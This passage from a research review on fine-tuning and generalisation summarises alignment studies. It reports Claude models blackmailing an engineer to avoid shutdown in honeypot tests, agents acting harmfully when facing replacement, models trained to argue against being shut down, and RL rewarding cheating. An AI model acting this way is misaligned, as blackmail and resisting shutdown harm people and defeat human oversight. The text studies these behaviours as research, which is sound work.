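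| Model and test | Before | Ordinary SFT | Theorem training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 30.6 | 23.4 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 40.4 | 35.6 | 45.2 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | 40.6 | 44.4 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, GeoQA | 36.0 | 34.6 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, GeoQA | 49.5 | 38.8 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B, GeoQA | 23.2 | 31.9 | 35.7 |

Theorem training beat ordinary SFT in every comparison, including some where ordinary SFT had made the model worse. Peng and colleagues conclude that SFT generalises poorly when models memorise the wrong things, and that memorisation itself is not the cause.

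Their comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of stating a rule. The MATH solutions are the same kind of terse human writing from which Chandra and colleagues' student models learned least, so almost any fuller explanation might have worked better. The theorem descriptions also add counterexamples and other material missing from the original solutions. A fairer control would expand the solutions to individual problems by the same amount without stating the general theorem.

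The sample answers also raise doubts about what the models learned. In one geometry problem, the theorem-trained Llama model correctly answers 28° but makes the kind of mistake that the training was supposed to prevent. After listing two equal sides, it gives the angles at A and B as equal, but those sides make the angles at A and C equal.

### Reasons and values in Claude's training

Anthropic faced a similar problem when it tried to stop its Claude models from misbehaving. In tests with fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for training examples that would prevent such behaviour in general, not only in those tests. They measured misbehaviour with honeypots, scenarios that give a model the chance to achieve its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research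 or framing someone for a crime.

The researchers began with about 10,000 scenarios much like the honeypot tests, in which Claude always resisted the temptation. In other runs, they used instructions about honesty, rules and human oversight to get Claude to discuss its ethical reasons as it responded, then removed the instructions before training. They also wrote a very different dataset in which Claude advises users facing ethical dilemmas. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in the honeypot tests.

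| Training examples | Tokens (millions) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions | 30 | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, good actions with ethical reasoning | About 30 | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 | About 1% |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 | About 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewriting of responses | 3 | 19% |

Training on the first dataset had only a modest effect, even though Claude made the right choice in every scenario. Adding the reasons for those choices helped much more. The advice examples achieved the same result as the largest honeypot dataset with one twenty-eighth as much text, and without showing Claude in a similar situation.

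The greater danger of training close to a test is that the test stops detecting the problem. Kutasov and colleagues report that this training lowered misbehaviour in the honeypots but not in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best overall in those audits. They saw the same contrast in released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on synthetic honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the tests. Those two models differ in other ways too, so the controlled experiments are better evidence.

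It is less certain that the reasons made the difference. In the final step of preparing the advice data, Claude rewrote each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should think and behave. Without this step, misbehaviour fell only to 19%, so discussing dilemmas was not enough. But rewriting can improve a response's recommendations and tone as well as its reasoning. Claude was also trained on text written by Claude, which may have been easier to learn from.

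Kutasov and colleagues then trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Few of these resembled the test scenarios, yet a large collection of them reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Models that could recall more of the constitution also tended to behave better, which suggests that they had learned more than its wording. But the models answered differently when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think, so they had not fully adopted the constitution as their own.

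The improvements from documents and good examples persisted through further RL, which improved the models more. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods are "not a replacement for good RL training", and they don't expect such examples to stop a model from learning to cheat if its RL tasks reward cheating.

### Teaching principles before examples

Training examples can be consistent with several principles, and earlier training on documents that explain the examples can determine which principle a model learns. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on identical conversations that expressed preferences for certain cheeses. Before that, they had trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to a belief in affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values. After the cheese conversations,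 the first copy preferred affordable items in areas such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

The researchers used the same approach to reduce harmful actions by AI agents facing replacement. They trained models on documents about principles for such situations, then on conversations that followed the principles. This reduced the rate of harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Training only on conversations, with the reasoning included, left the rates at 48% and 14% respectively.

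The advantage can disappear with enough examples. As the number of conversations with reasoning rose to 80,000, Qwen3-32B's rate of misbehaviour approached zero with or without the documents. Explaining the principles worked better than a short list of rules, but so did adding more detailed rules. Explanations were better at stopping models from twisting a rule to justify harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, they reduced such reasoning from 20% to 2%, while the detailed rules reduced it to 12%.

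### Trying the lesson in simpler settings

de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested whether giving reasons helps with much simpler behaviour. They trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions with the final answer in a box, then checked whether it also boxed its answers to questions about other subjects, such as gifts. It did so only 10.3% of the time. When every training response began with a sentence saying that the model always boxes its final answer, the rate rose to 94.5%.

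Much of this improvement didn't depend on the content of the stated rule, since a neutral sentence about the question belonging to a larger set raised the rate to 62.5%. The researchers can't explain why. Other neutral sentences had smaller effects, so the rule's content did matter. The rule also includes no reason for using boxes, so a model that writes it before answering may be following an instruction it has just given itself.

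They also trained models to show concern for animals and to argue against being shut down. Fuller explanations of these attitudes made the behaviour stronger in new situations. But the comparison responses still contained practical reasons, and the responses about shutdown still argued for keeping the model running, so the experiments can't show how much of the effect came from giving a reason.

When GPT-4.1, rather than the student, wrote the explanations, the behaviour was stronger but the student's GPQA score fell further. The alignment training developed by Li, Wichers and colleagues had the same problem. A released Qwen3-32B model trained this way on Claude's responses scored 46% on GPQA, compared with 70% for the original. De la Fuente and Conmy trained their own version with some of Qwen's answers to unrelated questions mixed in. It scored 69% and misbehaved in only 4% of the agent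 tests.

The order of training mattered. Adding Qwen's answers after the alignment training also restored the GPQA score, but misbehaviour returned to 41%, about the original rate. A separate test looked at what happened when models were later trained on harmless examples. A model trained only on aligned conversations lost up to 88% of its improvement, while one that had first trained on documents about the principles lost at most 39%. These results each come from a single run, but they suggest that later training can weaken a principle learned from good examples unless that training also helps preserve it.

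### What examples cannot supply

Better training examples can't remove every limit on the student. After eight passes through the same data, Kopiczko and colleagues' Qwen3-4B had learned its examples more thoroughly than Qwen3-8B, matching 96.1% of the training tokens compared with 91.6%. But it scored lower on new problems, at 29.1 compared with 33.4. Simpler examples can suit a small student better, as the experiments on mixing long and short reasoning showed, but they don't give it the larger model's capacity or knowledge.

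Filtering can make good answers more common in a dataset, but it can't add a solution that no person, program or model has produced. A student may still find that solution by combining familiar steps in a new way. The barrier is serious when the solution needs a step that is absent from the examples and that the student would almost never try.

Many of the best training examples came from models already trained with RL. DeepSeek and Alibaba used RL to train R1 and QwQ-32B, the main teachers in the OpenThoughts experiments. RL-trained models also produced Lin and colleagues' most useful game solutions, Hou and colleagues' most useful mathematics answers, and Anthropic's advice examples, which Claude wrote. These results show that a student can generalise after SFT without being trained with RL itself, but they don't show that it could have reached the same level if nobody had used RL.

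People or search programs can supply good training examples when they can solve the task and write the solution in a form the student can learn from. Lin and colleagues successfully trained a model on Sokoban using varied prompts and answers from a search program. Chandra and colleagues' best data for Gemma-2-9B consisted of human mathematics solutions that another model had reworded.

A developer can also use rejection sampling on its own model, without an RL-trained teacher. Calling this RL-free would be misleading, because the model still generates attempts and learns from those that pass a check. Some process has to find good behaviour and recognise it, and RL is one way to do both.

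For long reasoning, better data therefore seems to shift much of the need for RL from the student to the teacher. One developer can pay for a large RL run, and many others can then train students on the resulting model's outputs. This makes SFT far more useful than the claim that it only memorises would suggest. But a developer trying to surpass existing models has no such teacher, and must find new solutions through human experts, search or its own RL.
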